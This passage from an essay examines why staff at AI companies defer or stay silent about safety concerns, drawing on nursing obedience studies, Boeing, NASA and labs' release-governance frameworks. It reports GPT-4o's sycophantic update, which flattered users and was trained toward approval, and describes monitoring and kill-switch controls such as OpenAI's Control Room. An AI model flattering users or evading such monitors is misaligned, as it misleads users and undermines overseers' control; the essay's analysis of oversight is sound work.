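| Surgeon who discouraged questions (2014) | 19 of 27 students (70%) |
| Surgeon who encouraged questions (2014) | 5 of 28 students (18%) |
| Senior physician's wrong drug order (2020) | 24 of 48 teams (50%) |
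| Anaesthetist persisting with a failing procedure (2022) | 21 of 59 students (36%) |

The rates come from different tasks, so they can't be averaged into a general level of obedience. Hofling did not vary anything, and Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so it is unclear which change made the difference. Still, the range of rates rules out the popular reading of Hofling that professionals will do almost anything a superior tells them.

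Staff at an AI company usually know their managers and can talk to colleagues, so their situation is closer to that of the nurses in the 1977 study. But a new model is less familiar to them than Valium was to those nurses. If the company also restricts its test results to a few people, an evaluator may have nobody to consult, and her position becomes more like that of a nurse alone at night with an unfamiliar drug.

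About half of the nurses who complied with Dr Smith missed the overdose because they failed to check, so encouraging them to be braver would not have helped. The rest noticed it and assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. A reviewer at an AI company could likewise approve a deployment without reading how many tests were complete, or could read the number and assume the vice-president had a reason for going ahead.

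Asking people beforehand whether they would refuse is little help in predicting what they will do. Of 33 nurses and student nurses who read a description of the situation, 31 said they would refuse. They are only loosely comparable to the nurses who faced it, because they worked in another hospital, most were students, and nobody was pressing them by telephone. Even so, a survey in which staff say they would never sign a false claim should give an AI company little reassurance.

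Dr Smith's promise to sign later may have mattered too. The psychologist Stanley Milgram argued that obedient people see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for the result. Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sent questionnaires to 500 nurses about the last time they had carried out or refused an inappropriate order. The two groups did not differ significantly in background or circumstances, but they did differ in whom they held responsible for possible harm, as Milgram's theory predicts. Since the nurses answered afterwards, those who obeyed may have shifted responsibility away from themselves to feel better.

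When a company asks an executive to accept a risk in writing, evaluators may become less careful because they know someone else is responsible for the decision. Evaluators should therefore still sign for the accuracy of the evidence.

### When the other person does know more

Deference can be sensible. *Facing hierarchy*, a study of doctors in training, shows how hard it can be to separate deference to knowledge from deference to rank. In a simulated obstetric case, the doctors' supervising physician backed a wrong decision. One doctor explained afterwards that supervisors "have the clinical experience behind them". Another hadn't challenged the supervisor because "she's a staff so, and I'm in a training program".

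The first doctor gave a reason to think the supervisor might be right, while the second only described their positions. A more senior trainee whom the participants knew played the supervisor, so the role was enough to establish the hierarchy.

Suppose a security engineer tells Ruth that she needn't worry about the failed test because the customer version has no access to security settings. He knows the product better than she does and can show her the configuration, so she should probably defer to him. But if a vice-president tells her that he has launched twenty products and has a good feeling about this one, he has given her nothing to check. She can ask herself whether she would accept the same explanation from an intern. She would accept only the engineer's, because she could still check the configuration.

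Before deferring to an executive, Ruth should also make sure that he knows about the failed test.

Sometimes there is no time for an explanation, or the executive can't share it. During a security incident, staff should usually follow whoever is in charge and ask for the reasons afterward. If an executive relies on a confidential contract, Ruth can write that her approval depends on his assurance about it. This makes her deference open, and someone who can read the contract can check whether she was right to defer.

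### When everyone else seems satisfied

If only one of the nine colleagues nodding in a meeting has read the logs and the other eight trust him, their agreement may amount to one opinion, even though it looks like strong evidence that Ruth is mistaken.

They may also share her doubts. If all nine have noticed the failed test and each has a one-in-five chance of mentioning it, there is a 13% chance that nobody will (0.8⁹). If each has a one-in-twenty chance, the probability that nobody mentions it rises to 63%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but in reality they watch each other, and the longer the silence lasts, the less likely the next person is to break it. Of the 34 MBA students who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that other employees knew about the problem and were uncomfortable raising it too.

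The audience can also affect whether staff speak up. In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, healthcare workers read short descriptions of mistakes and said how likely they were to speak up. They were less willing to correct a senior physician's medication order in front of several other people, and more willing when the drug was especially dangerous. These are stated intentions, which Hofling's comparison gives reason to doubt. If the same pattern holds at AI companies, a launch meeting is a poor place to hear objections, because senior people are present, the audience is large and the harm may never happen. A manager will learn more by asking each person for a written view before the meeting.

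### Getting used to a risk

Sometimes people stay silent because they no longer see anything to object to. Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. A group departs from its own standard, sees no harm, and gradually treats the departure as the new standard. NASA did this with damaged O-rings before Challenger, and later with foam strikes before the loss of Columbia in 2003. This can happen without anyone being afraid to object, and each step can look reasonable to people who remember only the one before it.

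Hofling's nurses may have gone through a similar process. They said doctors often broke the rules by giving orders by telephone, and became annoyed if a nurse refused. A nurse who breaks a rule every week without harm is unlikely to see the next breach as a warning.

An AI company might cut its testing from four weeks to one for an urgent launch. Nothing goes wrong, so it allows one week next time, and after ten launches a new evaluator learns that testing takes a week. But ten launches without a failure are far weaker evidence than the company would want from a model, since at the usual 95% confidence level they rule out only failure rates above about 26% per launch.

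Companies do need to relax rules that turn out to be too strict, but someone should first argue for the change with more evidence than a run of good luck. If the team tested one model with both the full and the shortened schedule and found that the last three weeks of tests never changed a decision, it would have a reason to shorten testing.

On-call staff at OpenAI looked into a warning connected with the Hugging Face breach and let the evaluation continue. They may have seen odd behaviour from agents so often that it no longer alarmed them. They could equally have misunderstood what they were looking at, and it is unclear from the public accounts which happened.

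### Loyalty and money

A fifth of the MBA students had kept quiet partly to protect someone else. One didn't want his predecessor, who was about to retire, to look bad. At an AI company, an evaluator may know that the engineer who built a faulty monitor worked through several weekends to finish it. Telling him first is considerate, and he may fix the fault by Thursday. If he doesn't, and Ruth leaves the fault out of the launch document, customers unknowingly bear the risk of protecting him.

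Loyalty to a mission is harder to spot because people can mistake it for an argument. Someone who joined a company because she thought it was more careful than its rivals has a reason to want it to win, and may judge a flaw in its model more gently than the same flaw in a rival's. She can check for this by asking how she would judge the same test results if a competitor had published them.

Shares in the company can also bias staff, though perhaps less directly than outsiders assume. Suppose Ruth has $2m in shares that she will receive only if she stays. A delay that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost her $20,000, but if she were dismissed for objecting, she might lose the whole $2m. For someone in her position, the shares discourage objections mainly because she could lose them if dismissed, so protecting her from dismissal would remove most of the pressure.

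Shares can also make staff more cautious, since a disastrous launch could cost them far more than a delay. The effect probably depends on when they can sell. An employee who can sell next month has little financial reason to worry about a flaw that customers will discover next year. None of the experiments and interviews described here measured this, so it is plausible but has little evidence behind it.

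### Undue pressure at Boeing

The closest large-scale comparison to AI safety staff comes from aviation. The FAA doesn't have enough people to fully review every Boeing design, so it relies on Boeing employees to do much of the work on its behalf (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests.

In November 2016, at the height of the 737 Max's certification, Boeing surveyed its employees who did certification work on behalf of the FAA, and more than 520 took part. According to the House Transportation Committee, which received the survey from a whistleblower, 39% of those who responded believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. In their comments, they mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and confusion about their dual role.

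At a hearing in October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasised that 97% of employees in the survey understood the process for reporting undue pressure. The committee replied that he had ignored the 39%. Still, if 97% understood the process, lack of information was probably not the problem. Boeing's former chief engineer, John Hamilton, testified that managers had regular training in how to treat these employees and that the FAA had audited the company's response.

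A smaller FAA survey in 2021, after the crashes, seemed to find the same problem. Levin's *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reported that 35% of the employees raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. Aviación al Día put that at 11 people, which implies about 31 respondents, too few to show whether conditions had improved since 2016. Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues* quoted one employee who wrote of knowing "that my bringing up issues is not appreciated". Boeing said it had reminded managers to respect the unit's independence and supported a further survey.

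An expert panel later reported to the FAA on Boeing's safety culture, drawing on more than 250 interviews and seven surveys. It found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company. Interviewees, including members of the certification unit, questioned whether the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

AI safety staff share the dual role that Boeing's employees complained about, since the company that pays them also wants the model cleared. They usually don't act for a regulator and have less formal independence to appeal to, so they might face more pressure. But they may also find another job more easily than a specialist in aircraft certification, which would reduce the pressure. The 39% figure can't be assumed to hold at an AI company, and it measures how many people felt pressure, not how many changed an approval because of it. An AI company could ask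 its evaluators the question Boeing asked and publish the results.

### AI ethics workers and the people in the room

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues observed industry workshops and training programmes and interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. Co-workers mostly reacted well to these employees' goals, but the employees still met friction when they tried to put the goals into practice. They personally bore much of the risk of pushing for change, and the study found this particularly damaging to workers from marginalised backgrounds.

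A company can therefore be sincere about safety and still leave the burden of an objection on whoever raises it. Everyone in Ruth's launch meeting may want a safe model, but she is the one who has to tell the product team that it can't ship the feature it has promised.

In *Power and Play* (2024), Widder and colleagues studied how teams talk about AI ethics, both in a discussion game and in ordinary work. They found that people first work out how much power others have and how open those others are to criticism, then decide which issues to raise and how to present them. The researchers compare this with the political scientist James Scott's observation that people speak more frankly among trusted peers than in front of those with power over them.

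Staff may also soften an objection as they report it to more senior people, which can be more common than silence and harder to detect. A staff member might tell a close colleague that "the monitoring doesn't work", her manager that it "needs more validation", and the vice-president that it is "on track, with some follow-ups". Each version is defensible by itself, but the vice-president hears a routine update rather than an objection.

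Both studies looked at ethics work in technology companies, where the job may be to persuade product teams to take up an issue at all. Evaluators of advanced models have a more formal role in the release process, and their managers expect them to report faults. That should make it easier to raise an issue, but evaluators may still be tempted to soften it. Outside assessors who interview staff at OpenAI should expect franker answers when no manager is present, and should be careful about inferring agreement from a group discussion.

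### Good scores and uneasy testers at OpenAI

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new version of a model had generally done well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test of how a small number of users reacted to it. But some of the expert testers who try each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no test for it in its release process. It decided that the users' positive reactions outweighed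 the testers' unease, and launched the new version.

The testers had spoken up, but the people making the decision deferred to the metrics. Willison (2025), a technology blogger, thought this was OpenAI's biggest miss.

The metrics were especially ill-suited to resolving this doubt. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later acknowledged that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its A/B tests also counted such ratings, so they measured a kind of approval that OpenAI had partly trained the model to win.

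A simple calculation shows how much weight the testers' unease deserved. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious flaw of this kind, and users like 90% of both flawed and sound updates. A good A/B result then leaves the chance of a flaw at 5%, because flawed and sound updates are equally likely to produce one. Now suppose the testers feel uneasy about 60% of flawed updates and 20% of sound ones. Because their unease is three times as likely when an update is flawed, it raises the chance of a flaw to about 14%. That wouldn't justify cancelling the update, but it would justify spending a few days finding out what was bothering them.

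OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out to be fine. If they always had, their unease was weak evidence of a problem, and the decision looks worse in hindsight than it was. A tester can strengthen a vague doubt by saving the conversations that caused it and asking which scores would have been lower if the doubt were correct. If none would, good scores are no reason to drop the doubt.

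Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some updates, let volunteers try the model before launch. Its most important commitment was to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It had previously used tests for problems such as deception mostly to track progress. Testers no longer have to show that a strange personality is a safety problem before anyone will consider a delay, but leadership still decides how much concern is enough to justify one.

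OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in September 2026 is consistent with that promise. But researchers could describe what was wrong with that model, while the testers in April 2025 could not say what was wrong with theirs.

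## Who has the authority to delay or block a release

After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI agreed that worrying behaviour could be a reason to hold a model back, but the testers who notice such behaviour can still only report it to someone with the authority to do so. Objectors need to know who that person is, or they may spend the week before a launch trying to persuade someone who can't change the date.

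### Advice, consultation, blocking and automatic stops

If Ruth's role is only to advise, her manager can launch without reading what she wrote. If the company requires consultation, he has to ask for her view and wait for it, but he can still launch if she objects. If she has blocking authority, he can't launch until she agrees or someone with the authority overrules her. Under an automatic stopping rule, the company decides in advance that a particular event, such as a monitor missing an attempt to switch off security settings, halts the launch whether or not Ruth objects. Somebody then has to decide to resume it.

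A company that only consults its safety team can easily sound as if it lets the team block releases, because "the safety team reviews every model before release" is true in either case. The team's authority is clearer when it hasn't finished its review by the launch date, because if the model launches anyway, the team only advises.

The default outcome matters because staff often keep quiet. If evaluators only advise, the release goes ahead when a frightened or exhausted evaluator says nothing. Requiring her approval means that her silence delays the launch, and someone will ask her why.

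### What the companies' frameworks provide

OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations range from approving a deployment to asking for further evaluation or stronger protections. The group can therefore ask for what an underresourced team lacks, but leadership decides whether to provide it. The group has more control over threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. Under the April 2025 framework, it "reviews and approves" them itself, so it influences what staff test for, although it can't stop a launch.

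OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on a release and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that the board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the model was within the company's own risk thresholds. But the committee's directors depend largely on executives to tell them when a release might need to be halted.

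Anthropic's policy of May 2025 gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead with a model that had raised questions about a capability threshold, they had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The officer also had to make sure the policy had enough resources, so an evaluator who had completed only five of twelve tests could have taken the problem to the officer. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, was also a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, which gave him the standing to resist a launch but also a large stake in the company's success.

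Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework assigns the decision to committees. A model that reaches a critical capability level can go on general release only after an appropriate governance body finds its safety case adequate.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (May 2025, since replaced) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Teams that write the capability and safeguards reports | Teams that write the safety case |
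| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board, through its ordinary powers | Senior executives and Alphabet's board, through their ordinary powers |
| What the board sees | Reports it asks for, and the company's processes | The decision and supporting reports, before the company proceeds | The framework sets no specific duty to inform it |

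None of these arrangements lets an evaluator block a release. Google DeepMind's comes closest to requiring approval from people other than the chief executive, but its value depends on who sits on the committee and whether they are also responsible for the launch.

People who can change the rules have some power over every later decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lets the advisory group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, and others propose changes to it. The legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the board's committee "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days of the update, so an employee may learn why a rule was removed only after she needed the rule.

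### What a written threshold is worth

In her memo to Harris, Ruth could point to the company's limit of one unauthorised deletion per 1,000 tasks and ask whether the company had met its own standard. Without that limit, she would have had to persuade a senior colleague that one in 250 was too many, which would have been harder because he could have replied that she was being too cautious.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, so someone who fears an attack that could kill 200 people would do better to cite that document. It also requires the company to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions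 under which that reasoning might stop holding. If one of those conditions occurs, an objector can ask leadership to reopen the decision without claiming that it was wrong originally.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much discretion even a strict rule can leave. The 2025 framework required staff to "halt further development" at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified the safeguards and security controls that level needed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, noted that the company hadn't yet worked these out. In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August, pending their move to more secure systems. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation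 and set out stronger safeguards, and the company released the model that month.

An OpenAI employee could have argued in early August that the halt rule already applied, because the company had written in its governance framework that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. But that sentence described past practice and was not a promise, and OpenAI could reply that the pause and the new safeguards were what the rule required. The halt also lasts only until the company itself specifies a standard. The rule still did some good, because OpenAI had to publish something before it could proceed.

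In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework requires, encourages or only allows, and concluded that it lets the chief executive deploy models with very dangerous capabilities. That is a fair reading of who has final authority within management, so staff who object to a release can cite the framework's thresholds more easily than they can enforce them. The paper offers little evidence of how often executives have used that authority.

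### Anthropic's pause pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped this promise in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Kaplan told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while its rivals continued. The company also argued that capability tests were less conclusive than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that no developer could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish regular reports on risk and a plan for improving its safeguards.

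These reasons deserve some weight. If a company will break its promise when keeping it becomes expensive, staff are better off knowing beforehand. A strict threshold can also distort the evidence, because an evaluator who knows that crossing it will halt the company's most important project may feel more pressure to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Under a looser policy, she can report a high risk without automatically stopping the project.

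But the change makes objecting harder. Under the old pledge, someone who thought the safeguards were inadequate only had to show that they were. Now an objector must also address the company's position in the race, which executives know more about and rivals try to conceal. An objection can therefore fail even if it is right about the safeguards. Chris Painter of METR told Time that, without clear thresholds, danger might also increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

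InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. The delay is good evidence that a company can pause without having pledged to, but it is less useful to an employee who wants a pause that leadership has not chosen.

OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

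Altman and Brockman proposed common limits partly because a shared threshold would reduce the pressure from rivals. They suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Safety staff who object to a release would have trouble appealing to a threshold if only the people they disagreed with could measure whether a model had crossed it.

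### Reviews that companies bypassed or changed

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve significant releases of their shared technology. Its history shows how a company can bypass a review body without formally reducing its powers.

Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, according to Keach Hagey's biography of him, *The Optimist* (2025). One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the safety board's approval. Nobody mentioned the test during a long meeting with OpenAI's independent directors, and one of them learned of it only when an employee stopped him in the corridor afterward.

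Microsoft at first denied the Indian test when Kevin Roose of the New York Times asked about it in 2024. It then corrected itself and said that Bing, its search engine, had run small trials with an early version of the model. The safety board hadn't reviewed the trials beforehand, though it approved them later. Because Microsoft admitted this, the breach is much better established than the directors' wider complaints about Altman. Toner has said that Altman repeatedly gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, a later chair of OpenAI's board, replied that an outside law firm had found that concerns about product safety were not the reason for Altman's brief removal in November 2023.

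Later approval may mean that the trials did little harm. But once the product is in use, reviewers have to argue for withdrawing it, and the people who skipped the review have learned that they can skip it. The safety board also could not know that it was missing a case unless someone told it.

At Google, the dispute was over what reviewers were entitled to say. Grant and Weise reported in the New York Times in April 2023 that two reviewers had tried to stop the release of Bard, Google's first public chatbot, because they feared it would make inaccurate and dangerous statements. People familiar with the process said that Jen Gennai, who directed the responsible innovation group, edited the reviewers' document to remove their recommendation against the release and play down the risks.

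Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks for senior leaders to consider. She explained that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers weren't supposed to recommend whether to launch it. Google said it released Bard only as a limited experiment because of the internal debate.

Gennai's explanation is plausible, and it shows the fault more precisely than the accusation does. If the reviewers had no say over the launch, Google should have told them before they wrote their report. Even then, Gennai could have forwarded their recommendation with a note that it was outside their remit. The decision-makers would have learned that two specialists wanted to stop the launch, and could have weighed that as they saw fit. A company can easily protect advice from this kind of change by letting reviewers send their original text to the decision-makers alongside any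 summary.

GPT-6.1 Astra went better than Bard. The researchers' concerns reached people who could act on them, and OpenAI shelved the September 2026 launch. Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI could cancel its successor and still have a leading product. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the board had to use its veto. The episode shows that executives can accept advice they agree with, which is presumably true at any company.

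### The Preparedness team and OpenAI's November requirements

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report that different people in existing teams had each taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. Nobody seemed to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public.

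OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. She noted that the two sides agreed on how the work was divided, though they disagreed about whether what remained was still a team.

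Who holds this authority affects who can put the evidence together. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the Preparedness team was to collect evidence and recommended safeguards from across the company and report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. If each field has a separate lead, each lead can correctly report a tolerable risk while nobody notices that a model's hacking skills and its willingness to deceive are much worse together. Jain can still make that connection, but she also runs the department. However, a specialist who works beside the biology researchers may hear about a problem sooner than a central team would.

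On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published its requirements for each stage of a model's life: sandboxed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment after release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models have no live internet connection during training, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI accepts that safety cases will slow its releases, according to IT之家.

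For Astra, the company had also introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal use. Such an evaluation can catch only the failures it tests for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using an earlier model saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI later built new tests from those failures, but someone still needs the power to stop a model that has passed its tests.

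OpenAI's new stopping system, Control Room, partly meets this need. It gives every research job an identification number and checks it each time the job requests output from a model. If a researcher or an automated monitor orders a stop, Control Room blocks further requests within 35 seconds, though the research program itself may keep running. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this setting was already in force for frontier research in November.

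CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automated system has decided to stop the job. The September training run continued for hours after monitoring had flagged it, partly because staff were unsure whether it should have stopped. A faster switch wouldn't have resolved that uncertainty. Letting the monitor stop jobs automatically would remove the need for staff to decide, if the company trusts the monitor enough to tolerate its false alarms. OpenAI hasn't published the number of false alarms or how often it has used the kill switch.

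Raj reported a rule that research with agents needs an approved safety case, and Control Room may matter most for this rule. If the software enforces it, whoever approves the safety cases can block research by withholding approval. Microsoft could run its Indian trial without the Deployment Safety Board's approval because nothing in the software required that approval for the model to run.

### NASA's independent technical authority

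During launch in January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers didn't pursue the requests. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, and its seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme controlled both its own schedule and the technical standards that might delay it. Managers under pressure to fly could waive a requirement, and the safety staff who might object depended on the programme for money. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the standards, decide which events counted as anomalies and be the only body able to grant waivers. It would also verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost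 or schedule.

Under the recommendation, the programme can no longer exempt itself from safety requirements. If Ruth's company adopted it, Harris could still choose the launch date and the features, but he would need approval from someone who gained nothing from an early launch to raise the tolerable failure rate in the last week.

NASA later created technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medicine, and funded them separately from the programmes they checked. Programme managers remained responsible for their missions. If a manager and a technical authority disagreed, they could take the dispute up to NASA's administrator.

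The arrangement was publicly tested in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that NASA might lose the shuttle to foam damage but not the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station and wait for rescue. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objection but didn't appeal because they accepted this point about the crew, and Discovery flew safely.

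Griffin knew about the objection, answered its most serious part and took responsibility under his own name, none of which NASA's managers had done before Challenger. One safe flight doesn't show that he was right. The case also shows that an independent authority may lack a veto. Its objection forced the decision up to Griffin, and nobody could later say he was uninformed.

AI companies would find NASA's funding arrangement hard to copy. NASA could pay its safety engineers from a headquarters budget, outside the shuttle programme. At a company that mainly trains and sells models, almost all the money depends on the releases that the safety authority would judge.

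### Internal audit, the European code and the White House accord

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management among three groups, an arrangement known as the three lines of defence. Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) applies it to AI developers. The teams that build a model manage its risks directly. Risk and compliance staff advise those teams and check their work. Internal auditors then examine whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board instead of to the executives they audit.

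Ruth would belong to one of the first two groups, depending on how closely her team worked with the developers. An auditor might compare the tests that staff planned for the last ten launches with those they completed, then ask who had approved each exception. He wouldn't repeat Ruth's tests. He could discover that testing had shrunk from four weeks to one, even if every evaluator now considered one week normal. He might also have found that the Deployment Safety Board had never seen the Indian trial.

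In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argues that auditors would give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks. He concedes that they add friction, that senior management might capture them, and that they are useful only if they are good enough to spot ineffective practices. Audits are also slow, so they can change later launches but will rarely stop an imminent one.

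The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar provision. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assign responsibility for owning risks, supporting and monitoring how they are managed, providing assurance, and overseeing all of this work. They also agree to give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission doesn't say how much is enough, so a company can sign and still give Ruth time for only five tests. But she can cite the commitment, and a regulator could ask how the company decided that five were enough.

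The code also says that leaders should encourage staff to challenge decisions about severe risks, and that the people who assess those risks should have enough independence and the right incentives to judge them without bias. To gauge whether a company's risk culture is healthy, it suggests asking staff in anonymous surveys whether they feel able to raise concerns. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes the directors of the company's Irish subsidiary responsible for oversight in the EU. It is unclear how much they could do if executives in California disagreed with them.

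Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has linked its agreements with four outside assessors to this accord. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Altman had promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and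 that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

The assessors can embarrass OpenAI by publishing their findings, but the agreements don't give them a vote on whether to launch. A critical report published after a launch may still improve the next decision, provided executives expect the report to hurt them.

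### The case for and against a safety veto

The strongest reason to give safety staff a veto is that executives have an incentive to launch too early. Suppose a launch could cause $500m of harm and a delay that removed the danger would cost $5m. The company should delay if the chance of harm is above 1%. An executive who expects to leave the company before any harm appears might count only a tenth of it, and so accept a risk of up to 10%.

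A person with a veto can make the opposite mistake. If a launch goes wrong, people will remember that she approved it, but hardly anyone will blame her for the benefits customers missed during a delay. If she counts only a tenth of the losses from delay, she will block any launch with more than a 0.1% chance of harm. Over many launches, the delays could do the company and its customers far more harm than they prevent. She may also lose the veto, because executives will look for ways to reclassify launches as experiments or minor updates that don't need her approval.

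Executives can also capture the person who holds the veto. They can appoint a head of safety who rarely objects, or pay her mostly in shares that she would lose if dismissed. The company could then cite her veto as proof of its caution, although she would never use it. Many of Boeing's certification staff reported undue pressure even though they officially represented the regulator. Directors could reduce this problem by deciding the head of safety's appointment, pay and dismissal themselves.

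A second approver may make the first one careless. Suppose an executive alone catches 80% of unsafe launches. An equally good reviewer, working independently, would raise the total to 96%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, less than the executive alone. The company can reduce this effect by having them answer different questions. The reviewer might state whether the evidence supports the safety claim, while the executive states why the remaining risk is worth taking.

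A company that gives its safety lead a veto should also give her enough computing time to run her tests. If she could block a launch but had computing time for only five of her twelve tests, she would have to stop a model that might be perfectly safe or approve one she hadn't properly examined. She would probably block a launch once or twice, then start approving models she hadn't properly examined.

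A temporary block avoids some of these problems. The head of safety could stop a launch for ten working days, during which only the board's committee could lift the block, and it would have to give its reasons in writing. She could extend the block only if she had new evidence or a test was still in progress. An overcautious reviewer would then delay the launch by two weeks at most. An executive impatient to launch sooner would have to persuade people who could see the original objection. Ten days may be too short for a release that might cause irreversible harm, and it would be safer to hold that release until the committee votes to approve it.

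## Channels for recorded and anonymous objection

An evaluator who can't block a release can still have a right to an answer. When Ruth wrote to Harris, she had to set the deadline for a reply herself, and nobody was obliged to keep her memo. A company can settle these matters in advance by creating a channel, a standing procedure for objections with rules about who reads them and what happens next.

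### What a channel has to do

A channel first has to accept the objection. A form that requires staff to name the rule a colleague has broken doesn't work for someone who objects that five tests can't support a claim. The channel also has to protect the objector, either by hiding her name or by preventing people she has annoyed from deciding her pay and next assignment.

Whoever decides on the objection should gain nothing from an early release. That excludes Harris, who can supply facts but shouldn't judge a complaint about his own launch date. The answer should arrive before the launch and give reasons, because "we considered your concern and decided to proceed" gives Ruth nothing to check or appeal. The company should then file the objection and the answer together, so that an auditor or a director can later compare what staff predicted with what happened.

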